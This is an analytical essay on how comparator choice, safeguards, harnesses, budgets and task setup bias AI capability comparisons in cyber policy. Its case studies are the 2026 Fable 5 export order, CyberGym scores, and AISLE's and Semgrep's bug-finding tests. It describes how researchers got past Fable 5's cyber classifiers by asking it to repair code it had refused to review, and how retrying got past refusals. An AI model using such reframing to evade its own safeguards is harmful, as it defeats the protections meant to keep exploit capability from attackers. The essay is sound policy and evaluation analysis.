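# How the choice of comparator biases head-to-head comparisons of AI capabilities used in policy

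## What a comparison between two AI models measures

A head-to-head capability test gives two AI models the same tasks and compares how many each completes. The tasks may be exam questions, repairs to real software or staged attacks on a simulated computer network, and the result is usually a percentage for each model. Developers publish such scores when they release a model. Governments also run their own tests through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Many of these tests concern dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable serious harm, such as developing working software exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) or helping to make a biological weapon. The comparator, a term from drug trials, is the model, tool or treatment that testers measure another against.

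Several kinds of policy rely on these comparisons. An export control on a model, such as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, is harder to justify if people abroad can already get the same abilities elsewhere. A developer considering whether to publish an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, has to consider what the release would add to what is already available, because nobody can recall the copies. Defenders need to know how long they have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones as time for organisations to repair their systems before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. A three-month error in measuring that gap would make the estimate of preparation time wrong by the same amount.

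CAISI wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### What a model can do, and what the public can get from it

People use the same score to answer two different questions. The first is how much the model could do for someone with skill, money and no obstacles. The second is what a member of the public gets after typing in a request.

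The answers differ because developers restrict what users can get from a model. Model-level refusals come from training the model to decline certain requests. System-level safeguards are filters outside the model, such as classifiers that detect harmful requests, and they block or reroute the requests they flag. A rerouted request may go to a fallback, a weaker model that answers instead of the one the user asked for. The developer can switch off the filters outside the model for a test.

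*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish results from both before and after safeguards are added, because different decisions need different measurements. A model with dangerous abilities that reliably refuses to use them may be acceptable through a company's interface with restrictions, but clearly unsafe as a download. A model that refuses little but has no dangerous abilities may be safe to deploy, though its developer would need better safeguards before releasing a stronger successor. Properly measuring the full extent of a model's dangerous abilities requires a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, and outsiders often cannot get one. Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators mostly tested the version with safeguards in place.

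Refusals can hide a large difference in capability. In a hypothetical test of 200 hacking tasks, Model A can solve 140 (70%) but refuses 35% of the tasks at random. That is 70 refusals, 49 of them on tasks it could have solved, so it scores 91 (45.5%). Model B solves 90 (45%) and refuses nothing. Most readers would call these scores a tie, but Model A can solve 50 more tasks than Model B. Anyone who steals A's weights or finds a wording that gets past its refusals has a model that can solve 70% of the tasks.

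Yet the same two scores may fairly describe what users get. Someone who gives each task to each model once gets 91 solutions from A and 90 from B, and 70% would mislead that person. The result also depends on how many times the user tries. If A has the same independent chance of refusing on every try, only about 4% of the tasks are still refused after three tries, and A's score rises to 67%. Retrying does work on some real models. AISI, for example, got past occasional refusals by the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro by trying again.

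For open-weight models, the two questions have similar answers. The download does not include the developer's filters, and users can often remove refusal training with little effort. A test of a safeguarded closed model against an open-weight one may therefore compare what the closed model delivers with something close to the most the open-weight model can do.

### Three claims that sound alike

A parity claim is a claim that one model matches another on a stated capability. Two scores can be close because the models are similarly capable or because the test is too imprecise to detect a difference. With 50 tasks and scores near 50%, chance alone gives each score a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Drug researchers deal with this by setting a non-inferiority margin before the test, which is the largest shortfall that still counts as "no worse". Without such a margin,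 it is unclear how far one model can fall short of another and still "match" it.

To claim that "A trails B by N months", a tester finds an earlier model from the leading side that scored about as well as A and subtracts the release dates. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On long simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. These two comparisons gave a lag of "4 to 7 months". But equal lags can represent different gaps in capability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, so a lag that spans that April represents a larger gap than an equal lag during slower progress.

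The narrowest claim in a comparison between models A and B is that a particular output of A adds nothing for someone who already has B. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question more generally as what risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. The answer depends on the outcome measured. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on completing the multistage work itself. These findings can both be true because a person can write a feasible protocol without being able to carry it out.

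One of these claims does not establish another. Model B may reproduce a particular output of model A and still be much weaker overall. An open-weight model that only matches a guarded one still adds capability for everyone whose requests the guarded model refuses.

### What can differ between the two sides

A comparison measures particular versions of two models, and one product name can cover several versions. AISI tested two checkpoints (saved states of a model in development) of Mythos Preview, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the newer one was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attack ranges. Testing one side with an older checkpoint, a smaller model from the same family or a lower reasoning setting usually lowers that side's results. The choice of hosting company can lower them too. *Automated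 Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

Leaving safeguards on lowers a model's score on dangerous tasks, which makes a strong model with safeguards look like a weaker one without them. If a weaker fallback model answers some of the prompts and testers don't notice, the score moves towards the weaker model's. Switching off both the safeguards and the fallback makes the score too high if the comparison is meant to measure what the public can use. Switching safeguards off also doesn't always work. Bowen and colleagues point to cyber tests that Meta described as "without guardrails", in which the models still refused requests.

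The harness (also called a scaffold) is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected cases in which the harness mattered more than the choice of model. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own coding tool, while the six leading models in the standard harness were within 4.9 points of one another. Adding a single search tool reversed the order of two models. A better harness for one model raises that model's score, but a harness shared by both models can also change the gap between them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one change of harness, applied to both models, tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude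 Haiku 4.5. That result rests on 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Changing the harness does not always change a model's score much. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models through 642 repaired tasks in three harnesses. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 already solved more than 95% of the tasks, so a better harness could add little. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, offer a way to reconcile such findings. They find that current benchmarks rank complete systems (a given model in a given harness) with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, but rank the underlying models with a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. Such rankings are therefore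 a safer guide for a buyer choosing a product than for an official who wants to control a model that others will run in their own harnesses.

The inference budget is the limit on the tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), turns, attempts or money a model may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives results for short cyber tasks at two budgets. At 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of finishing work that takes a skilled person about 2 hours. At 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of finishing work that takes about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a small budget narrows the measured gap between them even when it is the same for both. Unequal budgets favour the model with the larger one. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want comparisons at matched budgets over a wide range,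 with the high end showing what a rich attacker could do and the low end what everyone else could do.

The result of a comparison also depends on how many attempts each model gets. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists one developer that reported cyber results as the best of 30 attempts and another that used the best of 12. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts and a 96% chance in 30.

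Elicitation is the work testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, by rewriting prompts, adding tools or choosing the best of several answers. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Putting more effort into eliciting one model therefore favours it in a comparison. AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models in its comparison with closed ones and says that it probably underestimated them slightly, which would make the measured gap too wide. Treating the models identically does not always solve the problem, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to score every model the same way, but allows prompts and settings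 to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It also tells testers to tune on tasks that they leave out of the final score, because tuning on scored tasks inflates the result.

A task's starting point determines how much of the work is done before the model begins. Testers can provide a whole codebase or only the faulty function, and a simulated attack can begin outside the network or already inside it. If the stronger model's advantage is in finding a way in, starting after that step narrows the measured gap. AISI's ranges, which have no active defenders, begin at initial network access, so a tie there doesn't show which model is better at breaking in. Starting from nothing can exaggerate the gap, because a weaker model that fails at the first step is never tested on later steps, which it might complete if a human attacker did the first one.

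The choice of tests can determine whether two models appear equal. Dan and colleagues found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash level on 591 of their tasks, but on the 51 hardest, Astra solved 46 and Gemini 30. Over the full set, Astra scored 96.9% and Gemini 94.9%, which looks like parity. Some of the difference on the hard tasks may come from how the team picked them, since a task qualified only if at least two of five model families had failed it. Still, tests that are too easy or too hard can hide a difference, because both models score near the top or near the bottom. Tests with leaked answers favour a model that uses them. On the older version of the benchmark, one frontier model copied published fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Once the testers blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those 351.

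Finally, a model's score can depend on who runs the test. A sponsor is a party that pays for or runs a comparison and has a stake in its result. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in its developer's own test and 77.6% in an open harness, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2% and 74.2%. Zhang and colleagues report a larger gap for xAI's Grok 4, which scored 72 to 75% in its maker's harness and 58.6% in a public one. Such gaps can arise without cheating, because developers know which settings suit their own model. The party that runs the test also picks the comparator, sometimes for practical reasons. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misbehaviour, VentureBeat reported, Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because it was incompatible with Anthropic's testing software. The direction of the bias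 depends on what the sponsor wants. A company selling a model gains from showing a wide lead over its rivals, while one fighting a restriction gains from showing that other companies' models can do the same things.

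## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government put Anthropic's two newest models under export controls three days after their release. Amazon's researchers had obtained one piece of exploit code from one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic contested the restriction partly by arguing that eight other models, all weaker by its own account, could produce the same thing.

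### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, has classifiers that detect requests about hacking and some other subjects and redirect them to the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the cyber filters. Anthropic released it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software. In its launch post, Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

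On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's filters. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without describing it.

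The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Center for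 AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Those terms leave it unclear whether the comparison with other models influenced officials.

### The bypass and the alarm

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, and most public details of the bypass come from her. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested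 the patches. Anthropic later added that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, explains that this could worry a government because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where a program is weak. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. On this reasoning, the danger was the underlying model, and the bypass mattered because it showed that the model's filters could fail. Another source blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

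Politics may also have played a part. Kahn repeats an Axios report that the administration viewed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and resented that Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer.

Amazon's reasons for testing the filters are unclear. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* points out that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and its cloud host. Amazon therefore stood to lose money from a ban, which makes it less likely that it raised the alarm out of self-interest. Amazon's researchers also seem to have compared models, since Moussouris writes that they put the same requests to Mythos and Opus, though she does not give those models' results.

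Moussouris considered the request ordinary defensive work. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic chose her, but she told *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her prediction was half right. Anthropic did block the technique, but it concedes that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. She complains in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders now get the weaker Opus 4.8 for such work.

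### Eight models and one demonstration

In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic described the flaws as few, minor and previously known, and said that other public models, of which it named only GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It gave a fuller comparison on 30 June, saying that "many less capable models", including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had. It also said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single vulnerability, and named eight: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

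Anthropic did not publish the prompts, the harness, the inference budget or the number of runs. It also did not say whether the models had to find the flaw themselves before exploiting it or were given a hint about its location. It gave no criterion for calling two demonstrations the same. "Could" can describe a model that succeeds every time or one that succeeds once in fifty tries. Only three models appear by name in the first part, and because both lists begin with "including", a reader can't tell whether Haiku 4.5 failed to find the flaws or Anthropic left it out.

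In early July, Anthropic published a follow-up post with more information about its classifiers and a scale for rating bypasses, but not about the eight-model test. Outsiders would also have needed the code to repeat the test, and in mid-June Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper.

If the results are as Anthropic describes them, they support only the conclusion that other models could have given an attacker everything the exploit demonstration did. Opus 4.6, one of the eight, has no safeguards that block cyber requests, so an attacker could have asked it directly. The missing number of runs matters little here, because even one success in several tries gives an attacker the code. Hints matter much more, because if Anthropic pointed the weaker models to the flaw and Fable 5 had found it alone, the weaker models did only the last part of the work.

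A task that every model passes cannot show that the models are equally capable. Drug researchers would say that it lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference that exists. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 could both write the demonstration for Amazon's flaw, but Anthropic did not claim that the models were equally capable. In the same post, it wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) provides evidence for this. When asked to build working exploits from Firefox browser crashes, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

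It is harder to determine what else the same request might have obtained from Fable 5. Amazon's researchers tried it on known and planted flaws, and Anthropic then compared the models on what those trials found. Someone who submitted a harder codebase for repair might have received fixes for flaws that weaker models miss. In Anthropic's test of unguided bug-hunting, Mythos 5 found a way to crash 80.0% of its targets, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. A successful bypass therefore shows the least a technique can extract, and reproducing that result with a weaker model doesn't show how much more the technique could extract.

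Anthropic replied that the technique only got past its "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, and exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Kahn likewise reports that the bypass did not unlock the most potent of those abilities, such as finding several flaws and chaining them into an attack without human help. That is plausible, because the classifiers treat requests to build a chain of exploits as clearly harmful. But the comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so someone would have to try the bypass on harder code to confirm it.

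The fix makes this gap more awkward. When the new classifier catches the request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 is among the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Unless that model's own safeguards intervene, the user loses very little. If the comparison captured everything the bypass could do, the classifier bought almost no security at the price of more false alarms. If it bought real security, the bypass could do more than the comparison captured. (It did, of course, help Anthropic get its models back.)

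Anthropic and the official who spoke of the Mythos bar could both be right, because they were in effect making different comparisons. Anthropic compared an output of Fable 5 with outputs of other models, while the official compared the underlying model with other models.

### The open letter and the government's testers

Security professionals also took up the comparison, and some overstated it. On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". About 100 people had signed by the next day, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatories on 16 June.

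The letter conceded that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and weaponising exploits but called them "not uniquely good at these tasks". It cited GPT-5.5, the latest Claude Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi 2.7, all of which could review code for flaws much as Fable 5 had done for Amazon. These examples support the claim about code review but not the one about weaponising exploits, where Anthropic's Firefox results show a tenfold difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. According to Moussouris, the other signatories had not read Amazon's report either.

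They were better placed to judge the harm to defenders, which many of them could assess from their daily work. Even so, their two arguments are in tension. The letter objected to taking "the best capabilities away from defenders", but if other models are about as good, defenders can switch to those and lose little. A stronger case against the order would drop the parity claim and argue that Mythos 5 is better than the alternatives, that defenders need it, and that Amazon's finding did not give attackers the model's distinctive abilities.

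Tests of the safeguards addressed the official's concern more directly than any comparison between models, because filters that hold prevent the public from using the stronger model behind them. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's summary of a government body's opinion and includes no figures. Before the release, an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour) in over 1,000 hours of testing. However, Anthropic disclosed at launch that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

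### GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5 on CyberGym

A second comparison entered the dispute while the controls were still in force. On 22 June OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for verified defenders that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported that the model scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark. Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* compared the two scores and asked why OpenAI could go ahead while Anthropic faced export controls. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* used the same scores to rank OpenAI's model above Anthropic's.

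CyberGym comes from UC Berkeley, although Axios calls it an internal benchmark. Wang, Shi and colleagues (*CyberGym*, 2025) built it from 1,507 flaws that developers had already found and repaired in 188 software projects. In the main version of the test, a model gets the code from before the repair and a written description of the flaw's type, approximate location and cause. The model must then write an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. CyberGym thus mostly measures whether a model can reproduce a flaw that someone has described to it. When Wang and colleagues first ran the test, the best systems solved about 20% of the tasks.

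Each company, however, produced its score by testing its own model. Anthropic switched Mythos 5's safeguards off and gave it one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. OpenAI said only that its figure came from "single-model evaluations" and did not give the number of attempts. Neither company described the harness it used. Settings can change scores on this benchmark a great deal. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5's score from 7.7% to 22.0% by turning on its "thinking" mode.

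The gap of 1.8 percentage points amounts to about 27 tasks, if OpenAI used the full set. If the scores are treated as coming from two separate samples of that size, the margin of error on their difference is about 2.6 points either way. Chance alone could therefore explain the gap, and the two totals don't justify saying that either model is better. Both models faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might be more precise, but it would require the individual results.

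The CyberGym scores don't justify calling the models equal either, because the test had become too easy to separate the leading models. The table lists those scores beside results from two harder tests in Anthropic's system card. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and counts how many of 16 steps a model completes from a crash to running its own code. The Firefox test, in the last column, measures the share of trials that ended in a working exploit.

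| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | Firefox exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78% | 88.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 69% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 40% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% (OpenAI's figure) | 34% | no score given |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% (OpenAI's figure) | no score given | no score given |

GPT-5.5 is two points behind Mythos 5 on CyberGym but scores less than half as much on ExploitBench. Anthropic had an interest in showing a wide lead, although it used the harness that ExploitBench's creators supply rather than its own. Two outside bodies also found Mythos models ahead of GPT-5.5. AISI, whose findings Anthropic quotes in the system card, found that early checkpoints of Mythos 5 outperformed GPT-5.5 on expert-level cyber tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5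 with Mythos Preview, which hid a large difference in their ability to write exploits.

GPT-5.5-Cyber may be much closer to Mythos 5 than GPT-5.5 is. On ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into working exploits, OpenAI reported a score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 25.95% for GPT-5.5. That is a gain of 13.55 points, compared with 3.8 on CyberGym. But Anthropic's system card has no ExploitGym score for Mythos 5, and OpenAI gave no ExploitBench score for GPT-5.5-Cyber. CyberGym was the only cyber test on which both companies had reported results, which may be why commentators used it.

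The pair of scores is weak evidence that the government treated the companies unequally in the case of Fable 5, and somewhat better evidence in the case of Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, and its filters had a known hole, whereas OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to verified defenders. But Mythos 5 also went only to vetted users, and the order still covered it. Officials would need evidence that GPT-5.5-Cyber falls below a "Mythos level" bar to justify that difference by the bar, and CyberGym can't show whether it does. The difference in treatment narrowed on 26 June, when OpenAI limited its next series of models, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety.

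### A severity scale that needs a comparator

On 30 June Anthropic also complained that developers and governments had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it had begun drafting a scale with four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works for.
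- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little human effort an attack takes. A technique that works on the first prompt scores higher than one that needs skilled prompting and many retries.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could obtain the technique.

The draft that followed in early July kept these criteria and added severity levels. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* lists five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the scale was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

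Capability gain is low if "existing widely available tools", including weaker AI models, can do what the jailbroken model does. For the Amazon bypass, the score would depend on which capability is scored. If it is the single exploit demonstration, there is no gain, because Haiku 4.5 matches it. If it is finding flaws in whatever code a user submits, the gain could be substantial, given Mythos 5's lead in unguided bug-hunting. Breadth is also debatable, because the technique unlocks one kind of task but possibly on any number of programs, and under the June proposal a technique that works on several targets scores high. Discoverability would clearly be high, since the press had printed the wording by 15 June.

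"Widely available" also needs a definition. GPT-5.5-Cyber presumably does not qualify, because only verified defenders can use it. Opus 4.8 does, but the score may depend on whether it is tested with its safeguards on or off. Whenever a developer releases a stronger public model, the measured capability gain from older jailbreaks shrinks, even though attackers can do as much with them as before. A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model also has a reason to look for comparators that match it. Anthropic's June proposal did not name an outside body to check the choice of comparator.

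## Two tests of whether small models can find the bugs Mythos found

In June 2026 Anthropic defended Fable 5 with its eight-model test, but in April critics had used the same kind of argument against the company. Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview and called its hacking skills too dangerous for general release. Within ten days, two security firms had tried other models on two of the bugs Mythos Preview had found and published opposite conclusions. Their tests differed most in how much code they gave the models to search.

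### What Anthropic claimed and how it searched

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote on 7 April that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in every major operating system and web browser. They reported thousands of serious flaws but could discuss fewer than 1% of them, because the rest were still unpatched. Their examples included a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, and a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD that can give an attacker full control of a server. Both are open-source operating systems. Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD bug and wrote a working exploit for it without human help after the initial request.

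Each search began with a whole project. The team put the source code and a running copy of the program in an isolated container and asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. To save effort, they had the model rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. They then gave each copy of the model a different file to focus on, starting with the highest-ranked, so the copies were less likely to find the same bug hundreds of times. Another copy checked the reports and dropped the trivial ones.

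About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old bug, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. On FreeBSD, the model scanned hundreds of files over several hours.

Anthropic was therefore claiming that the model could pick out suspicious code, recognise a flaw in it and turn the flaw into an attack.

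### AISLE's test on isolated code

AISLE, a start-up that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, tested the recognition step. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes taking the vulnerable FreeBSD function out of its file and giving it to eight models. He told them what the function did and which value came from the network, then asked them to assess its security. He sent each model one request and gave it no tools.

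All eight models flagged the FreeBSD bug. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD bug was harder. GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully and Kimi K2 explained most of it, but the other six got lower grades. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD bug as critical, called the OpenBSD code "robust". Fort calls this uneven pattern a "jagged frontier" and concludes that no single model is best at security work.

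Fort says these results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, because such a scan starts from a full codebase without hints. His prompts often included hints, such as a suggestion to consider "wraparound behavior", which is central to the OpenBSD bug. He also notes that the models had no tools and did not have to build an exploit. Tools might have improved their results.

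AISLE did not run Mythos Preview on the isolated functions, so the comparison has measured scores only for the small models. The choice of bugs also favoured Mythos, because Anthropic had picked them from the ones Mythos had found.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Soon after the post appeared, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and added a follow-up on 9 April. He gave the models both the vulnerable and repaired versions, three times each. Six models have complete results.

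| Model | Flagged the vulnerable code | Passed the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Sensitivity is the share of real flaws a test catches, and specificity is the share of sound code it correctly passes. Across the six models, sensitivity was 100% (18 of 18 runs) and specificity was 33% (6 of 18). GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 would have got the same scores by answering "vulnerable" every time without reading the code. The original result of eight out of eight could not reveal this, because that test used only vulnerable code.

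Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. But with just three runs, a model guessing at random would have a one-in-eight chance of judging the repaired code correctly every time.

Low specificity matters most when flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them are vulnerable. A model with 100% sensitivity and 33% specificity would flag all 10, along with about 6,660 sound functions, so one warning in 667 would be real. At 99% specificity there would be about 100 false alarms, and roughly one warning in 11 would be real. These models would probably raise fewer false alarms than the first example suggests, because a newly repaired function looks much more like a vulnerable one than most code does. Fort also suspects that his prompt pushed the models towards finding something.

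### Semgrep's test on whole files

Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, published *Needles and haystacks* on 17 April 2026. It reports eight runs for each of five models on the same two bugs. The models first got the whole file containing the bug, with a simple request to find the vulnerability. They then got only the vulnerable function. The table shows how many of the eight runs produced a main finding that at least partly matched the actual flaw.

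| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

These counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run records, which don't always agree with its totals. For DeepSeek R1 on the FreeBSD function, the records list four of the eight runs as successes, but the text describes all eight as misses or empty responses. In at least one run on the OpenBSD function, the model described the bug correctly and then concluded that the code was safe.

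Narrowing the task from a file to a function raised the number of successful runs from 3 of 80 to 67 of 80. Semgrep used the same models in both halves of the test and says it used the same prompt. This is better evidence of the starting point's effect than a comparison of Semgrep's results with AISLE's, because their tests differed in several other ways.

One of those differences was the scoring. Semgrep concluded that none of the models it tested found the bugs without "extremely revealing hints", but it scored answers strictly. The three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 runs on the isolated function. AISLE would have counted every run as a success, but none earned full marks from Semgrep, which also required the exact size of the overflow or the constant behind it. Scoring also affects the whole-file results. Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD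 function in seven of eight runs, but only after reporting a different bug. Counting such secondary findings raises the whole-file total from 3 to 21 of 80.

The prompts differed too. On the isolated OpenBSD function, Semgrep's models gave all three parts of the explanation in only 4 of 40 runs. The part missing from the other 36 appears to be the wraparound, which AISLE had given its models a hint to consider.

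DeepSeek R1 was the only model that both firms listed by name. It flagged the FreeBSD function every time for AISLE but no more than four times out of eight for Semgrep, which received three empty responses. Both firms had isolated the function, so a difference in starting point can't explain the gap.

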